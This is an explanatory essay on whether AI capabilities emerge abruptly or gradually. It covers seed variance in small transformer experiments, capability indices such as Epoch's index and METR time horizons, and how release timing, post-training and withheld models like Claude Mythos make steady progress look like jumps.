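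At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that generalised well to the longer sums and one that did not. The most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success at a certain size. The share of runs that succeeded, meaning those with more than 20% accuracy, mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of the successful runs. A graph with one run per size would show a jump if it happened to pass from a run in the low cluster to one in the high cluster. In a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick out one seed whose results across sizes formed a sharp step and another whose results formed nearly a straight line. The models had the same data and settings. (Using the same seed at two sizes does not make the runs related, because the seed produces entirely different starting parameters in each.)

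They then checked whether the clusters came from strict marking. For each sum, they took the loss on whichever token the model found hardest, and averaged this over the test:

error = (1/number of sums) × Σ (largest loss on any token of the answer)

This error changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so it cannot make a small improvement look like a sudden jump, yet the runs still fell into two clusters.

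These results conflict with both sides of the earlier dispute. If scoring fully explained the jumps, a continuous measure should have merged the clusters, but they remained separate. The size at which a single series of models jumps is also not a fixed threshold, since some smaller models succeed. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size, with highly successful runs first appearing quite abruptly at three layers or at two heads per layer. That was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run at each size would probably overestimate how large a model has to be.

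Averaging across runs can also mislead. In the counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of sizes as the models got wider, then rose again. Accuracy among the successful runs rose with width throughout, but fewer runs succeeded in that range. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the larger models were worse at counting.

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this by taking two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and resetting the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They trained many copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. The main experiments used 80 copies for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

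With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%. With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with 10%. The clusters at 10% were also visible in the loss, and a statistical test showed that a single cluster was very unlikely to produce the observed pattern (p < 0.001).

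This experiment is weaker evidence about frontier models than it may seem. The copies that scored near zero did worse than guessing, so they were failing to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. Most of the gap between the clusters therefore reflects whether a model relearned the format, not whether it knew any history or chemistry. The copies also shared nearly all of their starting parameters, unlike models from separate pretraining runs. Still, the experiment shows that chance can divide otherwise identical models into two groups even when they know mostly the same things.

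In another experiment, the two clusters corresponded to different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The correct rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fit both rules.

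Most three-layer models were right about 70% of the time on new sentences that distinguished between the possible rules. Most six-layer models were right 100% of the time, but some were right 0% of the time. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but chance influenced which one. Both groups would have scored almost perfectly on sentences like the training examples.

### Running out of training time

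Differences between finished models of different sizes can come from differences in when they learn. Let T be the step at which a run acquires a skill. T varies from seed to seed, and for some runs it may never arrive. If training stops at step S, the chance that the finished model has the skill is

q = P(T ≤ S)

If larger models tend to learn a skill earlier in training, as Baherwani and colleagues found for several elementary tasks in the Pythia models, more of them will have it when training stops. A graph of finished models would then show the skill appearing at larger sizes, even if the smaller models were still learning it.

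Here is a simple version with made-up numbers. Suppose that during each 1% of a run, a model that still lacks the skill has a fixed chance h of acquiring it. The chance that it has the skill by the end is then

q = 1 − (1 − h)^100

If h is about 0.1% in the smallest model, q is 10%. If h is 0.7% in a medium-sized model, q is 50%, and if it is 3% in a large model, q is 95%. Training the smallest model for ten times as long would raise q from 10% to 65%. The skill could still arrive within a few hundred steps in each successful run, so individual models can change abruptly even though the probability of success changes gradually.

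Du and colleagues' results also suggest that size and training time can partly substitute for each other. When they plotted performance against pretraining loss, checkpoints from their three model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a larger one that reached it sooner. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) likewise found, in experiments on artificial data, that larger transformers lowered their loss earlier in training than smaller ones. On this view, an ability appears "at 6 billion parameters" partly because developers stopped training their smaller models before those models reached the necessary loss.

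The single curve holds only for models with the same training text, tokenization and architecture, so a loss of 2.2 is not a universal threshold. It also describes scores averaged over thousands of questions, which could hide clusters in scores on a narrower skill. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained language models that had very different losses on MMLU, but their pretraining losses were similar and showed no sign of separate clusters.

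Running out of training time cannot explain all the differences between seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models until they stopped improving on sums of the lengths in the training data. The models in the failed runs had learned a method that worked for those lengths but not for longer ones, and there is no particular reason to think that more steps would have changed it. Baherwani and colleagues argue that the larger models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments succeeded more often because larger models learn attention patterns earlier. That is plausible for copying in the Pythia models, but nobody has shown that it happened in the addition experiments. Larger models might be more likely to learn the right method early, to learn it at all, or both.

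### Three sizes, one run each

Suppose a laboratory trains one model at each of the three sizes in the example above, where the chances of learning the skill are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95, and tests only the finished models. Each model either has the skill or lacks it. The probability that only the large model has the skill is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 42.75%. All the possible results are listed below.

| Result of the three runs | Probability |
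|---|---|
| Skill appears between small and medium | 42.75% |
| Skill appears between medium and large | 42.75% |
| A larger model lacks a skill that a smaller one has | 7.5% |
| All three models have the skill | 4.75% |
| No model has the skill | 2.25% |

With one run at each size, there is an 85.5% chance of a clean step from failure to success, and the step is equally likely to fall in either place. If two laboratories each ran the experiment, there is a 37% chance that both would find a clean step but in different places. Each could honestly report a "critical size", although the success chance has no special value at either boundary. With 20 runs at each size, they would expect about 2, 10 and 19 successes, which would show the gradual rise.

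A single successful run proves that a model of that size, with that training, can acquire the skill, which is the important fact for many safety purposes. One failed run is very little evidence that it can't. Even with a 95% chance of success, one run in twenty would fail, so a single failure does not rule out that chance at the usual statistical standard. Ten failures in a row would rule out any chance above about 26%. The laboratory would have to train 29 of the small models in the example to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success.

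Some skills do arrive reliably enough for one run to represent the rest. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes tests of subject–verb agreement in ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. None reached 2% accuracy by step 512, but all ten scored between 88.5% and 100% by step 2,000. Any one of these runs would have led researchers to nearly the same conclusion, but they would have needed several to know that, because a single run can also succeed when only half of the seeds acquire a skill.

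The problem also affects studies that follow models through training with only one run of each. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the development of three models with about a billion parameters each and warns that its findings describe "what these specific runs produced", not what the same model design and data would produce on average. Researchers need dense checkpoints to see when a run acquired a skill, and repeated runs to see how often that happens. They are likely to have very few repeated runs of the largest models, because each run is extremely expensive.

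## Jumps between released models and how to measure them

A big difference between a company's new model and its last one counts as a release jump only if it exceeds the earlier trend, since even a slow trend produces big differences over enough time. GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4 on the capability index described below, but it came out 29 months later, so the gain is only about 10 points a year. The choice of capability measure or trend can change whether a release counts as a jump.

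### Counting a jump in years

A convenient unit comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by a research group that studies how AI may develop. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement:

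size in years = (new score − previous best score) / (earlier gain per year)

In 2007, for example, the ratings of chess programs jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The formula's denominator depends on AI Impacts' judgement about how to extrapolate past progress.

AI Impacts also looked for large jumps in the history of technology. Single advances worth more than about ten years of progress seemed rare on measures that people cared about. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though it had not finished the survey. It left out measures that go from zero to a positive number, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress. It was not convinced by any argument that AGI would be an exception to the low base rate of such jumps, but considered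 the question open.

No AI release discussed here comes close to a jump worth ten years of earlier progress. At 6 points a year, the slower of the two rates below, such a jump would be 60 points. The best public models gained about 36 points in total between March 2023 and June 2026. The AI jumps people argue about are worth months of earlier progress, or a year or two at most, although models now improve a lot in a few months.

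### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at exactly 130, and GPT-5, at exactly 150, anchor the scale.

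The other scores are estimates with error ranges, which are wider for the highest-scoring models. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, has a 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7, or 2.8 points. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, has a range of 159.3 to 165.8, or 6.5 points. The formula suggests one reason. A model that gets nearly everything right on a benchmark must be well above the benchmark's difficulty, but its score gives little indication of how far above, so the index needs a supply of harder tests.

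Epoch fitted a straight line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, leaving out "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. That line rises 6 points a year. A second line, fitted to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024, rises 14 points a year. Around each line, Epoch drew a band that should contain the next record-setter 90% of the time. The band allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line.

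The lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises less than 2 points in seven weeks, which is smaller than the error range of most leading models' scores. A new record is therefore weak evidence of a jump, and the new leader may not be better than the old one.

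All 13 record-setting models on Epoch's reasoning line fall inside its 90% band, so none of them stands out as an obvious exception. This is partly expected, because Epoch fitted the line to those same models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive unit: the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It tests models on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra estimates that this horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

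A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, then the longest on record, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Tasks had to be about ten times shorter for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

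METR can only put an upper limit on a model's ability if the model fails some of its tasks, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. This was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign of acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, objected that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. He quoted METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

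The estimates also change with the tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old error ranges. This supports the ranges, but it also means that small differences between models may disappear when the tasks change. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization may measure a model some time after its release or skip it entirely, which leaves gaps in the record.

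### How big a jump was o1-preview?

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out 12 weeks earlier, on 20 June, and held the record at 130.0. Epoch's data of September 2026 put o1-preview at 135.8, a gain of 5.8 points. (Its smaller sibling o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher, at 136.6.)

The table converts the 5.8 points into months of progress at five rates. Two of the rates are simple calculations from pairs of record-setting models, and the 8.3 figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis of data up to December 2025.

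| Where the rate comes from | Points per year | Progress equal to 5.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.0 | 23 months |
| Epoch's line for non-reasoning models | 6 | 12 months |
| Epoch's earlier analysis, before April 2024 | 8.3 | 8 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (February to June 2024) | 11.4 | 6 months |
| Epoch's line for reasoning models | 14 | 5 months |

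Nearly three months had passed, so the jump exceeded the trend by about nine months of progress if the trend was 6 points a year, and by about two months if it was 14. The size of the jump to o1-preview also depends on which earlier record-holder on the index it is measured from. It is almost two years when measured from GPT-4 and six months when measured only from Claude 3 Opus.

Epoch calculated the rate of 14 from models released on or after the day o1-preview came out, so it isn't an "earlier trend" and nobody could have used it at the time. In hindsight, it shows that o1-preview was an early point on a steeper line.

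Even against the slower trend, the jump is less clear than it looks from the 12-month figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about a point below Epoch's non-reasoning line, so part of the gain only closed that gap. On the day of its release, o1-preview was about 3 points above the line, or half a year ahead, but still inside the line's 90% band (127.3 to 137.7). The error range for o1-preview's score was 132.2 to 139.3.

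METR's time horizons give a different result again, and on their own they give no reason to call o1-preview a jump. In the figures Epoch reproduces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of 18.7 minutes and o1-preview 22.2 minutes, with error ranges that almost entirely overlap. The increase is a quarter of a doubling, or less than two months of progress at the long-run rate. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes.

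### A step or a steeper slope

A step and a change of slope look the same on the day they happen. After a step, progress continues at the old rate, so new models stay about the same distance above the old trend, whereas after a change of slope that distance grows.

In September 2024, o1-mini scored 4 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models. By August 2025 the gap had grown to about 12 points: GPT-5 scored 150, while the line extended to its release date reaches about 138. A single step of 4 points cannot account for a gap of 12, so most of what looked like a jump in late 2024 was the start of faster progress.

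There may also have been a small step. Epoch's two lines do not meet, and on the day of o1-preview's release the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the older rate. Epoch's earlier analysis could not show a step because it required the two segments to join. Its best fit had the rate rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, with a 90% range for the date of March 2023 to August 2024, all before o1-preview. But a method that allows only changes in slope will fit a step as an earlier change in slope, so the date is not strong evidence that the acceleration began before reasoning models.

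The earlier analysis found that two segments fit better than one straight line, and the advantage was fairly robust when Epoch resampled the data. It did not compare the two-segment fit with a smooth exponential curve, which would have no particular date when progress sped up.

### Jumps that users noticed

People who use models every day often report jumps they noticed in their own work rather than on a chart. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Willison (2026) dates the first to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Before then, he had not relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, its default result was generally right. OpenAI's November models had a similar effect on its coding agent.

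Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, below the 153.1 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, and about 4 points below the trend, so it was not a jump at the frontier. It was a slight jump for Anthropic's customers. It scored 3 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released eight weeks earlier, and the trend predicted a gain of about 2 points over that time.

Opus 4.5 did set METR's record, at 289 minutes, five days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 162 minutes. The new score was nearly 80% higher, but its error range ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so it includes the older model's score. Willison saw a change in reliability, but METR's closest measure of it, the 80% horizon, was about the same for Opus 4.5 as for older models. Either his tasks differed from METR's in some way that mattered, or a modest improvement was enough to change how he worked.

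His second inflection point is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Willison found that, given a goal and suitable tools, it would keep trying things until it solved the problem. When asked to help fix a display glitch in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a small logging server. Fable 5 set a record on the index, at 162.5, but by less than a point. The trend value for that day was 162.0, so the model was about two weeks ahead of the trend.

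For someone who used only Anthropic's models, it was a large jump. Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, had scored 157.7, so these users got about four months of progress in 12 days. OpenAI's customers had been able to use GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, since April.

The third is in 3D modelling and game development, in September and October 2026. In August, Willison had Fable 5 build a game that looked right but played badly. He later told Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, to make a dull strategy game much more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and the result was entertaining. Epoch's September data came too early to include Opus 5.5. A composite index might miss this sort of change anyway, especially if few of its benchmarks test that field, just as the average loss can hide a new skill.

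### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. Many people thought it was a leap. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that it reached roughly 16 hours on METR's measure, a noisy estimate at the upper edge of the range METR could test. Opus 4.6's range of 5.3 to 66 hours already included 16 hours, so METR's result cannot show how large the step was.

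Epoch's data have no score for Mythos Preview, but Willison describes Fable 5 as the same model with security work blocked. If Mythos Preview had matched Fable 5's score in April, it would have been 3 points above the trend, or two and a half months ahead, and still inside the 90% band. Fable 5's score is only a rough substitute, because two more months of development may have raised it and the security blocks may have lowered it.

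The more important dispute is about Anthropic's rate of progress. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and published a report on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation included models Anthropic had not released.

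The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the points and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit quite well.

In Epoch's public scores, the size of Anthropic's speedup depends heavily on Fable 5. Anthropic's best models improved by about 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From there to Fable 5, they improved by 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Opus 4.8, 12 days earlier, the rate was 16.4 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast. The frontier as a whole kept improving at about 14 points a year, so some of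 Anthropic's gain on this scale was catching up with its competitors.

The internal models could settle the matter, because after a one-time jump, later models would improve at the old rate. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported, so outsiders mostly have to trust METR's account.

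### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to address the ceiling on its own measure in an update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but their human completion times are estimates, which adds some error.

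Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer automatically, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

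This makes "the model jumped" an even less complete claim. A model could be far ahead of the trend on tasks with checkable answers without a comparable gain in judgement, and most of the tests behind the familiar charts use tasks with checkable answers. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### How a steady improvement can change everything for a user

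Willison's experience with Opus 4.5 makes sense if usefulness has a threshold. Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand in T minutes, or spend c minutes describing it to an agent and checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails the programmer has to do the job by hand after all. The expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − p) × T

so delegating saves time only if p is greater than c/T. For an hour-long job with 30 minutes of describing and checking, the break-even point is 50%. At 45% the agent costs the programmer 3 minutes on average, and at 55% it saves 3 minutes. That is a small change in the average, but a sensible programmer would delegate none of these jobs before it and all of them afterwards.

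The threshold for delegating varies with the job because some results are much quicker to check than others, and success rates vary too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the threshold were 40%, the shorter tasks would have become worth delegating between those months, but the longer ones would not. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Whether a researcher at the company noticed a sudden change this year might therefore have depended on the work they do.

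Use of the agents grew faster than their success rate. The median researcher's daily usage, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October. Thresholds would produce this pattern, but so would longer jobs or running several agents at once.

A capability index can't show the date of such a change, because the threshold depends on how AI performs on real tasks rather than the tidy ones the index measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in actual research. In OpenAI's data, the length of real-world task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so this may not hold everywhere.

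Dangerous uses can have thresholds too. A model that finds security flaws is of little use to an attacker until it can also work out how to exploit them, and then it is very useful. Mythos Preview could do both, so Anthropic held it back, although by the rough estimate above it was less than three months ahead of the trend.

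## How gradual development appears as a jump at release

Even if a company improves its models a little every week, the public can see an abrupt jump because the improvements become visible only at release. The size of the jump depends on how long the company waited between releases, what it changed in that time, and how long it held the finished model before releasing it.

### Long gaps between releases

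If an ability grows at a constant rate, then

visible step = growth rate × time since the last release

If a company's models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, releasing one every six weeks produces steps of about 1.6 points, while waiting two and a half years produces a step of 35 points. Both are exactly on trend, so neither is a release jump, but the 35-point step will look like one to anyone who doesn't divide it by the time between releases.

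METR's time horizon grows by doubling, so the calculation uses a power of two. With a doubling time of seven months, roughly the long-run rate,

growth factor = 2^(months between releases / 7)

GPT-4 came out about 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that the time horizon grew 36-fold over the first interval and 25-fold over the second, and considers both consistent with the longer trend. The table compares these figures with the formula and adds the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 according to METR's January 2026 re-measurement.

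| Step | Predicted growth | Measured growth | Excess, in months of trend | Doubling time that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (Epoch AI) | 29x | 36x | 2 | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (Epoch AI) | 18x | 25x | 3.5 | 6.2 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (METR, January 2026) | 18x | 61x | 12.5 | 4.9 months |

By Epoch's figures, the long wait explains nearly all of both steps. A single doubling time of 6.4 months would predict both to within about 10%. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the seven-month rate comes from a series of models covering the same years.

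METR's later figures fit the seven-month trend less closely. When METR tested the same models on a larger set of tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes, which puts GPT-5 a year ahead of the trend. The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in GPT-4's short horizon. Rounding it up to 4 minutes lowers the growth from 61-fold to 54-fold.

Epoch could not compare the three models on one exam, because by the time GPT-5 came out, most of the tests on which GPT-3 had scored respectably were too easy to be useful. OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, and o4-mini 99% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For each step between models, Epoch therefore chose benchmarks that were prominent at the time and difficult for the older model, and it found large gains on both sets. Tests that the older model fails leave the most room for improvement, so these results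 are better evidence that both steps would have seemed big than that they were equal in size.

Whether people experience such a step depends on which models they used in between. In Lee's rounded figures, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 got a 45-fold increase in one day, while someone who also used o1 got a 10-fold increase and then a 4.5-fold one.

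Frequent releases can make the same progress look like a stall. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes the disappointment of people who had expected a leap, and argues that progress had felt slow partly because it was split across many smaller releases. It calls GPT-5 a solid improvement in line with the trend, "but nothing like a step change".

### OpenAI's loss measurements

Scores at release mix the effects of pretraining, post-training and tools. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a rare look at pretraining on its own by publishing *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the log-perplexity of 13 base models (pretrained but not post-trained) from GPT-3.5 onward. He also proposed common limits on development based partly on this measure. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI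 speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a much later model about 0.76. Raising e to the negative of the log-perplexity gives the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the right tokens, which was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

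These small differences in loss correspond to very large differences in capability. OpenAI associates GPT-3.5 with fluent conversation, GPT-4 with productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year. After it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, groundbreaking results began to come one after another.

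So the change seemed sudden even to people inside the company who could see the loss. All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of this, as it did for GPT-3's sums, because one invalid step makes a whole proof fail. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the better base model and how much from the reinforcement learning that followed. Even if the whole gain came from the base model, 0.76 isn't a measured threshold, because the ability could have appeared at any loss between that model's and its predecessor's. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

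### Larger training runs

Developers choose a computing budget for each training run, so the computing power used to train their models rises in steps. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI had historically trained each whole-number generation of GPT with about 100 times more computing power than the last. A better-trained base model then arrives all at once, even if the company's supply of chips grew steadily.

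A hundredfold step need not be a departure from the trend. The computing power behind the very largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes

log 100 / log 5 ≈ 2.9 years

This is 34 months, the same as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Larger training runs cause a jump at release only when computing power rises by more than expected for the time between releases, such as when a company falls behind and then catches up.

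Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably broke the pattern with GPT-5 by training it with less computing power than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. This estimate counts only the final training run. Total spending on development, including experiments, was probably higher. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times as much computing power as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its rivals. Larger runs therefore cannot explain most of the progress that users saw between 2023 and 2025.

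### Better post-training on a similar base model

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, notes that the loss series shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The main exception was the larger GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

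During that flat stretch, scores on Epoch's index rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Someone who tracked only the base models would have missed most of this progress. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what the model can do without lowering its log-perplexity, and OpenAI lists this among the measure's weaknesses.

Post-training can produce a jump because it starts from a base model that already exists. A company that finds a better method can apply it without waiting months for another pretraining run. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, a model with only $20 million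 of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could perform equally well. The real saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch had limited data.

Developers could also extend the early gains with little extra compute. Epoch cites one estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase adds only 9% to total training compute. The second makes post-training as large as pretraining and adds about 80% to the total. A third would multiply the total by five and a half. Progress can therefore be fast for perhaps a year, after which developers have to weigh more post-training against other uses of their computing power.

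Sometimes an ability exists before the release that reveals it. OpenAI says that GPT-4 was already proficient at chain-of-thought reasoning, and that this motivated the later work to elicit it. The public therefore had a model with the beginnings of this ability for a year and a half before o1-preview, which seemed new because of it.

The timing of the acceleration in benchmark scores fits this explanation. Epoch AI fitted several candidate curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three: its own index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released. But the timing is weak evidence by itself, since companies were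 changing many things in 2024.

Comparing companies is more informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread whose later posts discuss the METR report on Anthropic, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not accelerate that year. Their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had earlier. A simple explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning doubled the rate at each company, and Anthropic adopted it later.

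According to thezvi, METR instead found that most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep bending upward. A one-time change of method would leave a steeper but fairly straight line, which is what nostalgebraist sees in the sparse data so far.

### Holding a model back

Companies usually have a model for some time before the public does. If this delay were always the same, it would not create any jumps, because the public would see the company's internal progress at its true pace, only later. A change in the delay does alter the steps. If internal ability grows at a constant rate,

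visible step = growth rate × (time between releases + delay before the earlier release − delay before the later one)

Suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year, and it releases two of them three months apart. If it waits equally long to release each model after finishing it, the public sees a gain of 3.5 points. If it held the first model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but the second for one month, it finished them eight months apart. The public then sees a gain of 9.3 points in three months, although the company's rate of progress never changed. If the delays were reversed, the model released second would have been finished first, and the public would see a decline.

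Something close to this happened at Anthropic in 2026. The public first heard of Claude Mythos through a leak. *AI #162*, a newsletter from that week, reported that Anthropic had a model larger than its Opus line, believed it offered a "step change in cyber capabilities", and would keep it internal until the company was ready. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but the model it released on 28 May was the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It did not release Fable 5, which Willison described as a restricted version of Mythos, to the public until 9 June.

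So Anthropic had the stronger model at least 51 days before it released the weaker one. The jump customers saw between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came from the order of release, and is not evidence that Anthropic developed anything quickly in the 12 days between the two releases.

However, the delay made Mythos look less exceptional compared with the whole industry. The frontier rises about 2.4 points in 63 days, the time between the announcement and Fable 5's release. A model 3 points above the trend in April would be only about half a point above it by June, which is where Fable 5 was. Withholding a model can therefore create a jump for the company's customers even if the model is close to the industry trend by the time it is released.

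### Several changes at once

A release often bundles largely unrelated changes. GPT-5 was a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. Interconnects also notes its lower price and longer context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). A user who found GPT-5 much better might have been responding to any of these, or to getting a reasoning model automatically for the first time.

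If a developer makes three separate changes to a product, there are eight possible versions, one for each combination of changes. The developer can build and test all eight. The public sees only the version with none of the changes and the version with all three, so it cannot tell which change mattered, or whether two of them worked only in combination.

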